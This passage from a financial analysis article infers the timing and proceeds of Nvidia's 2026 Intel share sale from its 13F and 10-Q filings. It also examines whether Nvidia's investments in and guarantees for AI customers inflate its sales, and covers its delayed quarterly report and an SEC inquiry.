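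These amounts don't show when the first two releases happened, because both fell within a year of all three balance sheets. But a first release in late June would explain why Nvidia's holding shrank by a quarter in the following three months. US securities rules also generally make buyers in a private placement wait six months before reselling on the open market, and for Nvidia that period ended on 26 June.

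If this schedule is right, Nvidia could have sold only 53.7 million of its Intel shares, worth $7.5 billion, on 30 June. The other $22.5 billion of the stake reported in the August headlines would have been locked up.

Much of the SpaceX stake was also locked up. It was worth $13.1 billion at the 5 August price, but on 26 July Nvidia was free to sell only $5.9 billion of all its listed securities. More than half of the stake must therefore have been locked up, unless SpaceX's price was much lower in late July. Intel accounts for the whole long-term amount, so the SpaceX lock-up was probably due to end within a year.

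### The November filing

Nvidia filed its Form 13F for 30 September on Monday 16 November, again on the last day allowed. It listed the same eight companies, worth $48.3 billion in total, 23.8% less than in June. The September values below come from AktienCheck, and the Nokia share count is from its *Intel-Aktie* (2026).

| Company | Shares on 30 June | Shares on 30 September | Change in shares | Value on 30 June | Value on 30 September |
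|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 122.8 million | 130.5 million | +6.3% | $20.98 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Intel | 214.8 million | 161.1 million | −25% | $29.99 billion | $19.4 billion |
| CoreWeave | 47.2 million | 47.2 million | none | $4.70 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Coherent | 7.8 million | 7.8 million | none | $3.07 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Synopsys | 4.8 million | about 4.3 million | −10% | $2.15 billion | $1.9 billion |
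| Nokia | 166.4 million | 72.9 million | −56% | $2.21 billion | $0.7 billion |
| Nebius | 1.2 million | – | none reported | $0.33 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Generate Biomedicines | 0.8 million | – | none reported | $0.01 billion | $0.01 billion |

Trading and falling prices each account for about half of the $15.1 billion drop. At June prices, the Intel, Nokia and Synopsys shares that Nvidia no longer held were worth $8.9 billion, and the SpaceX shares it had added were worth $1.3 billion. Trading therefore reduced the total by $7.6 billion, and lower prices reduced it by the other $7.5 billion.

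Intel's shares fell more than 3% to about $54 on 17 November, the day after the filing. AktienCheck's article on the sale called it a signal that nobody in the market could miss, though the information in the form was almost seven weeks old. Nvidia gave no reason for selling, according to AktienCheck's *Intel Aktie Prognose*, which interpreted the sale mainly as profit-taking.

Some commentators found it reassuring that Nvidia had kept three-quarters of its Intel shares. If those shares were locked, Nvidia had sold every share it could, so keeping the rest isn't evidence of confidence in Intel. The sale doesn't mean Nvidia had lost confidence in Intel either, since it may have wanted cash for other investments. It sold an even larger part of its Nokia stake in the same three months.

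### The case for a July sale

No document gives the date of the Intel sale. But Nvidia still held all the shares on 30 June, so its accounts for the fiscal quarter that ended on 26 July should show whether it sold them by then or later.

Nvidia received $7.2 billion from selling equity securities in that quarter. In the previous quarter it had raised only $26 million, all from non-marketable stakes, according to its first-quarter report. But the June form listed the same number of shares in each company as the March form. So if any of the $7.2 billion came from holdings on the form, Nvidia most likely sold those shares in July.

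Only three holdings on the form shrank between June and September. The Nokia and Synopsys shares no longer listed were worth about $1.45 billion at June prices, so even if Nvidia sold all of them in July, about $5.8 billion of the proceeds must have come from elsewhere. A quarter of the Intel stake would roughly account for that amount.

Nvidia's unrealized gains on listed securities provide stronger evidence. The figure for each period covers only securities that Nvidia still owned at the end of it. The figures for the first two quarters add up to $14.9 billion, but the figure for the whole first half was only $12.5 billion, because it leaves out securities that Nvidia owned in April but not in July. Those securities had therefore gained about $2.4 billion between January and April.

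The missing Nokia and Synopsys shares can't have gained that much, since they were worth only $1.45 billion at the end of June. A quarter of the Intel stake had gained about $2.0 billion over the same months, which leaves $0.4 billion for everything else Nvidia sold.

Nvidia is much more likely to have sold the missing Intel shares in a single sale in July. It could in theory have raised the money by selling warrants and convertible preferred shares that were not on the form, but the value of those it held rose from $9.2 billion in April to $10.8 billion in July. Nvidia would also have had to sell securities with a similar value and gain to the missing Intel shares, and then sell the Intel shares in August or September.

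### The price and the cash gain

Intel's share price fell from $139.63 to about $92 between 30 June and 24 July, so the price Nvidia received depends on which days it sold on. Two calculations suggest that it got about $110 a share.

About $1.5 billion of Nvidia's second-quarter gains probably came from shares it had sold. If all of that came from Intel, the shares had risen about $28 each from their 26 April price of about $82.50, which implies a sale price of about $110.

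The other calculation starts from the $7.2 billion of proceeds. If Nvidia also sold its missing Nokia and Synopsys shares in July, they would have raised $1.1 billion to $1.45 billion at their September and June prices. The remaining proceeds work out to $107 to $114 per Intel share. The two results could agree partly by chance, because some of the $1.5 billion may relate to Nokia shares or a private stake.

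The table compares this estimate with the lowest and highest plausible averages for a July sale. Gains are before tax.

| Assumption | Average price | Proceeds | Gain over $23.28 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sold at the end of the fiscal quarter | $92 | $5.0 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Intel accounts for all $1.5 billion of gains on sold shares | $110 | $5.9 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Intel accounts for all $7.2 billion of proceeds | $134 | $7.2 billion | $6.0 billion |

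The result would be similar if the sale came later. Intel's shares closed at $97.52 on 10 August, according to Intel's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), and at $120.23 on 30 September. At those prices, Nvidia would have made between $4.0 billion and $5.2 billion.

Nvidia almost certainly recovered the full $5 billion it had invested in Intel by selling a quarter of its Intel shares, since it needed an average price of only $93.12 per share to do so. But the cash gain of about $4.7 billion was less than a fifth of the $25 billion paper gain on 30 June.

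The shares Nvidia sold in July would have been worth $3.1 billion at the 4 December price of $58.21, about $2.8 billion less than it received for them. Its other 161.1 million shares were worth $9.4 billion. If Nvidia has not traded any Intel shares since September, its $5 billion investment has become roughly $5.9 billion of cash and $9.4 billion of stock. That is a total gain of about $10 billion, two-fifths of the gain at the end of June.

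On the inferred schedule, another 53.7 million shares leave the lock-up on 26 December 2026. At the early December price, selling them would raise about half as much as selling the first quarter of the stake did.

### Where did the extra SpaceX shares come from?

finanzen.at's *SpaceX Is Now Nvidia's Biggest Stock Holding, Ahead of Intel* (2026) warned against reading the 7.7 million added shares as a bigger bet on SpaceX.

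Nvidia could easily have bought the shares. At prices between $107 and $171, they would have cost $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, compared with the $16 billion it spent on equity stakes in its third fiscal quarter. On 26 July it also had a $1 billion equity forward contract, an agreement to trade shares at a later date. If that contract was for the 7.7 million shares, the price was about $130 each, which is within SpaceX's price range that summer. But Nvidia doesn't say which company's shares the contract covers, so this is weak evidence that they were SpaceX's.

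The shares may instead have come from a conversion like the one that turned xAI stock into SpaceX stock. SpaceX also bought Cursor, an AI coding tool, and Nvidia had invested in Cursor's developer in 2025. If SpaceX paid Cursor's owners in stock between July and September, Nvidia would have received new SpaceX shares without spending cash. Neither explanation fits the size of the increase better than the other.

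### The delayed quarterly report

Nvidia's quarterly report (10-Q) for the October quarter should help to settle these questions, but the company had not filed it by 5 December. Nvidia usually files on the day it announces its results, which this time was 17 November. Large companies have 40 days from the end of the quarter to file, according to Reuters' *Nvidia likely to delay its quarterly financial report, Semafor reports* (2026), so the deadline was Friday 4 December. That evening Nvidia told the SEC that it would miss the deadline and use a five-day extension, which ends on 9 December. The last time it filed a quarterly report late was in 2006, during a review of its stock-option practices, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia atrasa entrega de resultados trimestrales y señala "debilidades" de control interno* (2026).

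None of the reasons Nvidia gave for the delay concern its shareholdings. Its independent directors have been investigating since 8 November whether Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, led to breaches of US law or company policy. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned as chief executive on 23 November. Nvidia is also reviewing whether certain shipments to Taiwan complied with US export controls. According to a UBS analyst cited in finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reportedly Set To Miss Today's Deadline* (2026), Nvidia had earlier attributed the delay to a question about which risks it needed to disclose.

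Nvidia also admitted "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, including executives' failure to report relationships that could create conflicts of interest. According to AktienCheck's *Nvidia Aktie* (2026), it withdrew its earlier statements that these controls were effective, including those in the April and July 10-Qs. The estimates of the Intel sale depend on figures from those two reports. The figures still stand because Nvidia says the weaknesses caused no errors in its published accounts, according to RTTNews' *NVIDIA Delays Quarterly Filing Following Internal Review* (2026).

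The most useful number in the new report will be Nvidia's nine-month proceeds from selling equity securities. If Nvidia sold the Intel shares by 26 July, the total could be only slightly above the $7.2 billion already reported. If it sold them later, the total should be at least $12 billion. A low total would practically confirm a sale by 26 July, but a high one could also reflect sales of other stakes.

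The notes should also make it possible to check the lock-up schedule. The amount locked through December 2027 should equal 53.7 million shares multiplied by Intel's closing price on 23 October, the last trading day of the quarter. If the notes show that Nvidia reclassified around $1 billion of private stakes as listed securities, that would suggest it got its SpaceX shares through a conversion. A much smaller amount would make a purchase more likely.

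## Do Nvidia's investments in its customers inflate its sales?

Nvidia's support for its customers probably adds to its sales, mainly to AI clouds and AI developers that could not otherwise afford all the hardware they want. Nvidia's published figures don't show how much. The amount is probably modest while chips are scarce, because Nvidia could sell most of them to other buyers, but it would grow if supply caught up with demand.

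### Suppliers, partners and customers

Of the eight companies on Nvidia's Form 13F, only SpaceX, CoreWeave and Nebius are mainly customers. Intel and Nokia are mainly partners, and Coherent and Synopsys are suppliers.

The table leaves out Generate Biomedicines because Nvidia's $14 million holding is too small to matter. The costs come from TechSpot, except that the upper figure for customers uses $11.4 billion, the highest estimate of what Nvidia paid for its SpaceX stake. Nvidia has not disclosed what its Nebius shares cost.

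| Group | Companies | Value on 30 June 2026 | Share of the total | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Intel, Nokia | $32.2 billion | 51% | $6.0 billion |
| Customers | SpaceX, CoreWeave, Nebius | $26.0 billion | 41% | $12.4 billion to $13.8 billion |
| Suppliers | Coherent, Synopsys | $5.2 billion | 8% | $4.0 billion |

The cost of Nvidia's stakes matters more here than their value, because an investment gives a customer only the cash that Nvidia paid it. SpaceX received no cash when Nvidia's stake in it rose in value. Customers are the largest group by cost, with more than half of the total.

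### Support that is not on the form

Most of Nvidia's support for its customers does not appear on the Form 13F. Its stake in OpenAI, at about $30 billion, is larger than its three listed customer stakes combined. It has also invested in Anthropic, the French AI developer Mistral and the British self-driving company Wayve, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia's web of AI bets*. Nvidia announced on 27 October 2026, too late for the November form, that it would buy $3 billion of stock in a share sale by Meta, one of the largest buyers of AI hardware.

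By 26 July Nvidia had promised to invest another $25 billion in AI developers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies, if certain conditions are met. It expected to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027. In the July quarter it received warrants to buy shares in listed companies, and it valued the warrants at $824 million. It deferred most of the benefit in its accounts, so the warrants probably came with commercial agreements that it had yet to carry out.

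Nvidia has made other promises that cost it money only if a customer or partner runs into trouble. The October figures come from Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). A dash means Nvidia had given no figure.

| Promise | July 10-Q | 25 October 2026 | When Nvidia pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with AI clouds | $36 billion | $32 billion | The AI cloud cannot sell its capacity |
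| Data-center leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | – | No other company has taken over the lease |
| Guarantees of AI clouds' leases | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion | The AI cloud defaults |
| Guarantees for OpenAI's Ohio data center | up to $105 billion | up to $105 billion | OpenAI defaults |
| Credit support for power and systems | – | $9.5 billion | Terms not published |

Nvidia introduced the current agreements with AI clouds in the July quarter. The cloud buys Nvidia hardware, and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity the cloud can't sell, usually for six years. If another customer offers a better price, the cloud can stop serving Nvidia and sell the capacity to that customer. Nvidia then receives a share of the revenue if the deal meets certain criteria. Nvidia already had a similar agreement with CoreWeave, which lets CoreWeave sell Nvidia unused capacity until April 2032.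 That agreement started with an order worth $6.3 billion.

The $105 billion promise is for a campus in Pike County, Ohio, where the developer SB Energy is building data centers for OpenAI. Nvidia signed it in August 2026, after the July quarter ended. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia will cover defined parts of its rent and power bills. The guarantees take effect in nine phases as buildings are completed, starting in fiscal 2029, and shrink over each 20-year lease. They end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

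In July, the financial adviser Viram Shah explained in Mint's *Nvidia’s $750 billion circular financing loop* that a guarantee carries a different risk from a stake. An investor in shares can lose only what it paid, while a guarantor pays nothing at first but may later owe a large sum, like a father who co-signs his son's home loan. At the time, Nvidia's guarantees totalled $3.5 billion, and the press was discussing one of $250 billion for OpenAI. Shah thought that Nvidia had not been "round-tripping" its own money so far, but that a guarantee that large would be a step towards it. The guarantee Nvidia signed a month later was less than half that size.

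### The argument, premise by premise

Critics rarely set out the whole argument, but it needs four premises:

1. Nvidia gives its customers money or makes it easier for them to borrow.
2. The customers spend much of that money on Nvidia's products, either directly or by renting computing power from a cloud that buys them.
3. Nvidia would have sold less without this support.
4. The people and businesses that use AI do not pay enough to sustain the purchases.

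If all four are true, Nvidia's revenue overstates the lasting demand for its products. If only the first three are true, Nvidia's support still raises its sales, but those sales could be sound.

Nobody disputes that Nvidia finances customers. Some of its contracts, such as those for the AI clouds and the Ohio campus, also tie the support to purchases. When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, the customer is usually freer in how it spends the money, although the first plan for OpenAI came close to a direct exchange of investment for chip purchases. Smith (2025), in *Should we worry about AI's circular deals?*, quotes Bloomberg's summary of that plan, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion to help OpenAI build data centers and OpenAI would fill them with millions of Nvidia chips.

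It is much harder to establish whether the support raises total sales, though Nvidia's own account suggests that it does. In its July 10-Q, Nvidia wrote that AI clouds and AI developers had strong demand but lacked access to investment-grade financing, which could hold back Nvidia's revenue growth. It expected the new agreements to let AI clouds install "incremental" Nvidia hardware, meaning hardware they would not otherwise have installed.

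But Nvidia also reported that it could not get enough supply for everything it wanted to sell. If production is the limit, helping CoreWeave buy chips mostly makes other customers wait and has little effect on how many Nvidia sells, though the extra demand may help keep prices high. Paulo Carvão of the Harvard Kennedy School, interviewed by The Straits Times in late October, agreed that supply still limited the market. He expected demand to grow for another 12 to 18 months before levelling off.

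Nvidia may have a reason to influence who gets its chips. The largest cloud companies can design their own AI chips. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, argued that Nvidia is building up AI clouds because those clouds won't develop competing chips (Asianet Newsable, *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*). If he is right, the financing protects future sales more than it raises current ones.

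Evidence on the final premise varies by customer. Gil Luria, head of technology research at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, contrasted sales to Microsoft with sales to CoreWeave. If Microsoft buys chips because OpenAI needs them to serve a paying business customer, the money ultimately comes from someone who uses AI. If CoreWeave buys them with Nvidia's money, the sale isn't evidence that such a user exists, although CoreWeave may well find one. Carvão saw nothing inherently wrong with helping clients but thought close ties made it harder to judge whether demand was sustainable.

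Nvidia's money may have helped xAI before SpaceX took it over, but that money is now a small part of what SpaceX can spend. SpaceX's listing raised $85.7 billion, more than seven times the highest estimate of what Nvidia paid for its xAI stock. AI cloud companies still depend on Nvidia much more, because many are heavily in debt and their lenders value Nvidia's backing.

### A $10 billion example

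Suppose Nvidia pays a fair price of $10 billion for new shares in a customer, and the customer spends all the money on Nvidia's products. Nvidia's gross margin was 75% in the first half of fiscal 2027, so the products would cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to make.

Nvidia pays $10 billion for the shares and gets $10 billion back for products that cost $2.5 billion to make, so it ends up with $2.5 billion less cash. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit, and it owns a stake that it values at $10 billion. The result is the same as if it had swapped the products directly for the stake.

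If the customer spends a fraction *s* of the money on Nvidia's products and the stake is later worth *V* billion dollars, Nvidia's total gain in billions of dollars is 7.5*s* + *V* − 10. The table ignores taxes and operating costs.

| Share spent on Nvidia's products | Revenue | Gross profit | Total gain if the stake doubles | If it keeps its value | If it loses three-quarters | If it becomes worthless |
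|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 billion | $7.5 billion | $17.5 billion | $7.5 billion | 0 | −$2.5 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $3.75 billion | $13.75 billion | $3.75 billion | −$3.75 billion | −$6.25 billion |
| None | 0 | 0 | $10 billion | 0 | −$7.5 billion | −$10 billion |

Nvidia's high gross margin makes this kind of deal look very safe. If the customer spends the whole investment on Nvidia's products, the stake can lose 75% of its value before Nvidia loses money. A supplier with a 20% margin would lose money once the stake fell by more than 20%.

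The table counts all the profit on the sale as a return on the investment, but that is right only if Nvidia would not have sold the products otherwise. If another customer was waiting for them, Nvidia would have earned the $7.5 billion anyway. The return on the investment would then be only the gain or loss on the stake, and Nvidia could lose the full $10 billion. When products are scarce, the investments are therefore less likely to inflate Nvidia's sales, but also less likely to pay for themselves through extra sales.

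The example also shows how Nvidia's results could overstate its performance when an investment fails. If the stake becomes worthless, the $10 billion loss reduces net income but not revenue, operating income or non-GAAP earnings. Investors who looked only at non-GAAP earnings would see the profit on the sale but no sign that the customer had failed.

### Why equity purchases do not measure circular sales

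Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on equity stakes in the first half of fiscal 2027, equal to 24% of its $177.8 billion revenue in that period. The share of its own sales that Nvidia financed could be higher or lower than 24%, because this ratio doesn't measure it.

The ratio is too high for several reasons. The $42.4 billion includes stakes in suppliers, such as the $2 billion Nvidia paid for Coherent shares in March. Customers also spend money on buildings, power, staff and other companies' equipment, and may keep some for later years. Nvidia's investment in a customer adds nothing to its sales if that customer would have bought the same hardware with other investors' money.

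Other factors make the estimate too low. Guarantees and agreements with AI clouds can support sales even when Nvidia buys no shares. Customers can also borrow against the money they receive. The company that buys chips for xAI had $1.9 billion of equity and $3.5 billion of debt, so each dollar of equity paid for $2.84 of equipment.

The ratio also varies widely between quarters. In the third quarter Nvidia spent $16 billion on stakes and had revenue of $115.8 billion, a ratio of 14%. Nothing suggests that its sales had become that much less circular in three months.

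Most of the cash Nvidia collected from customers in the first half came from sources other than its own investments. Revenue was $177.8 billion, but customers' unpaid bills grew by about $25 billion, so Nvidia collected about $153 billion. Even if all $42.4 billion of its equity purchases had come straight back as payments, the other $111 billion would have come from elsewhere. Some of that could be money from Nvidia's earlier investments, but its private stakes were worth only $22.3 billion in January.

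Those sales may still not all be sustainable, because customers can also borrow too much from banks and bondholders. In October 2025, Smith summed up the circular deals as AI companies borrowing more to invest more in AI. Sales financed by other lenders are safer for Nvidia than sales it finances itself, but the orders would still stop if those lenders lost confidence.

Nvidia's mix of customers gives a rough idea of where its support could matter. In the third quarter, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its products, up 71% from a year earlier, while AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, up 195%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The second group therefore accounted for 41% of total revenue but more than half of its growth.

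Most of Nvidia's support for customers goes to AI clouds and AI developers, so critics have reason to look closely at that growth. But the group also includes many businesses that Nvidia doesn't finance. Some of Nvidia's money may also come back through hyperscalers. Nvidia estimated that one "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses for itself, generated a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's cloud customers.

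### Nvidia's defense

In August 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, acknowledged the "circular" label but said Nvidia "sees it differently". According to TechSpot, she described the stakes as investments in once-in-a-generation companies with limited downside. Jensen Huang told CNBC that AI developers are the first startups to need tens of billions of dollars before they can make a profit, and that someone has to provide that money.

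Huang explained why the startups need money, but not why their supplier should provide it. Michael Cusumano, a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management, said Nvidia does so because it earns more than it can easily use, and that it is "essentially becoming a bank". If it built its own data centers instead, it would compete with its biggest customers and might attract antitrust complaints. Luria said that Nvidia finds parts of the AI industry that invest too little and fills the gap, an approach he called unprecedented but apparently successful.

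The claim of limited downside is true of the shares, because Nvidia can't lose more than it invested. It is less convincing for the guarantees, which Nvidia has capped at far more than it has paid any single customer.

Nvidia had already denied that it depends on financing its customers, saying in a leaked memo that it "does not rely on vendor financing arrangements to grow revenue" (Jacobs, *Nvidia's $4 trillion rise raises questions about financing its own customers*). Critics had compared it to Lucent, a telecoms supplier that collapsed after using such arrangements to drive sales in the late 1990s. The investor James Anderson thought Nvidia's deal with OpenAI was not quite like what telecoms suppliers had done then, but had "certain rhymes" with it.

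The memo is right that Nvidia could sell most of its products without financing anyone. But the memo doesn't fit well with the July 10-Q, in which Nvidia described its support for AI clouds as a way to deal with a possible limit on its revenue growth.

### Would a downturn hit Nvidia twice?

Nvidia's investments would carry a risk even if they had no effect on its sales. TechSpot warned that a slowdown in AI spending could, in the same quarter, reduce both Nvidia's chip sales and the value of its stakes in customers. Carvão argued more broadly that disappointing demand could hurt chipmakers, data-center builders and their lenders at once.

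Autumn 2026 provided a partial test. Shares in the AI cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN each fell at least 30% in October as investors worried about tighter credit for AI projects. By mid-November CoreWeave was more than 70% below its record high and its bonds traded at distressed prices, according to NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'*. Nvidia's own shares fell 36%, from a record $243.37 in October to $155.46 on 17 November, according to AktienCheck.

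Nvidia's CoreWeave stake was worth $4.1 billion at the end of September, so a 30% fall cost it at least $1.2 billion. Nvidia had bought almost half of those shares for $87.20 each in early 2026. By the end of October, each share was worth no more than about $61.

Nvidia's sales kept growing despite the fall in the share prices. Revenue rose 20% from the previous quarter in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the next one. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so the forecast implies average weekly revenue only about 4% higher than in the October quarter. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72%, which would leave its weekly gross profit about the same. But its forecasts tend to be cautious, and it had just beaten the previous one by 7%.

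The two losses therefore did not happen in the same quarter. This is only weak evidence against the warning, because investors were reacting to credit conditions and, in November, to turmoil in Nvidia's management, while demand for chips stayed strong. Share prices also change faster than orders. If AI clouds can't raise money because their shares and bonds have fallen, they will buy fewer chips several months later. Nvidia could still suffer both losses, first on its stakes and then on its sales.

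A loss of sales would probably be much more serious than a loss on the investments. If all of Nvidia's roughly $110 billion of investments lost half their value, the loss would equal a little over nine weeks of operating income at the third-quarter rate. If quarterly revenue fell by 25% at the same margin, Nvidia would lose about $22 billion of gross profit every three months, and the total would exceed the investment loss within a year.

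Nvidia's commitments to suppliers could add to the damage. By October it had agreed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, mainly memory chips, up from $119 billion six months earlier. The total is more than three times the value of all its stakes. Nvidia expects $203 billion of it to fall due in fiscal 2028. It can cancel or postpone some of the orders, but in a downturn it might have to pay for parts it no longer needs.

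The guarantee for OpenAI's data center would matter only in a downturn in fiscal 2029 or later, because its first phase doesn't start until then. The agreements with AI cloud companies could cost Nvidia money sooner. They oblige it to rent capacity when other customers don't want it, which is also when Nvidia is likely to be selling fewer chips.

### A more selective policy

Kress announced a more cautious approach on 17 November, telling analysts that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees" now that customers could get money from more sources. She was interim chief executive at the time because Huang had resigned five days earlier after disclosures about his personal conduct, as Mint (2026) reports.

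Nvidia would help suppliers before customers, according to Observer. When it did help customers, it would give priority to land, power and the building shell, which a data center needs before any chips arrive. Customers without an investment-grade credit rating would have to show "solid offtake", meaning buyers for the computing power. This requirement addresses the critics' main worry by providing some evidence that users will pay for the chips.

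Kress also clarified that, under the existing contracts, Nvidia's agreements with AI clouds take effect only if the clouds raise their own financing and Nvidia accepts the finished capacity. Nvidia can reduce or drop its commitment if a project falls too far behind schedule. The maximum amounts therefore overstate what Nvidia is likely to pay.

News outlets drew opposite conclusions from the call. In their headlines, Observer announced the end of "no-strings" financing, while Asianet Newsable said the financing would continue. Asianet Newsable was closer, since Kress promised ongoing but "disciplined and selective" support for AI clouds. Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding* also stressed that Nvidia had not announced a withdrawal. Shares in Nebius and IREN rose more than 10% in overnight trading, and CoreWeave's rose 9%. Nvidia's strong results probably helped, but the size of the gains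 suggests that investors had feared Nvidia would stop its support completely and that they still consider it important.

It is too early to tell from the amounts whether the policy has changed. Nvidia's commitments to AI clouds fell by $4 billion between July and October and its guarantees rose by $9.5 billion, but both changes came before Kress took over. Huang, who had made most of the deals and defended them, returned as chief executive on 23 November and could reverse her approach.

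### The SEC's accounting inquiry

On 20 November Reuters reported that the SEC's enforcement staff were examining potential accounting issues at Nvidia, citing two people briefed on the matter. The Wall Street Journal had first reported the civil investigation three days earlier, saying it covered whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. A source told The New York Times that the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges (Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia’s accounting as its stock suffers worst run since 2008*). Nvidia's shares fell 14% that day.

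Neither Reuters nor The New York Times could say which accounting issues the SEC was examining. Both mentioned that Nvidia had changed how it breaks down its revenue by country. Nvidia now uses the location of a customer's headquarters instead of its billing address, and Singapore disappeared from the breakdown as a result. IBTimes UK's *Why the US Securities and Exchange Commission Is Investigating NVIDIA's Accounting Practices* (2026) points out that it is also unknown whether the SEC is looking into that change.

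Several reports on the inquiry also discussed Nvidia's financing of customers, because critics think this makes the quality of its revenue harder to assess. In October the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, had said the agency was checking whether AI companies told investors enough about their risks, but he was speaking about the industry in general. No report has identified Nvidia's stakes, guarantees or agreements with AI clouds as the subject of the inquiry. The SEC has not accused Nvidia of wrongdoing, and it closes many investigations without action.
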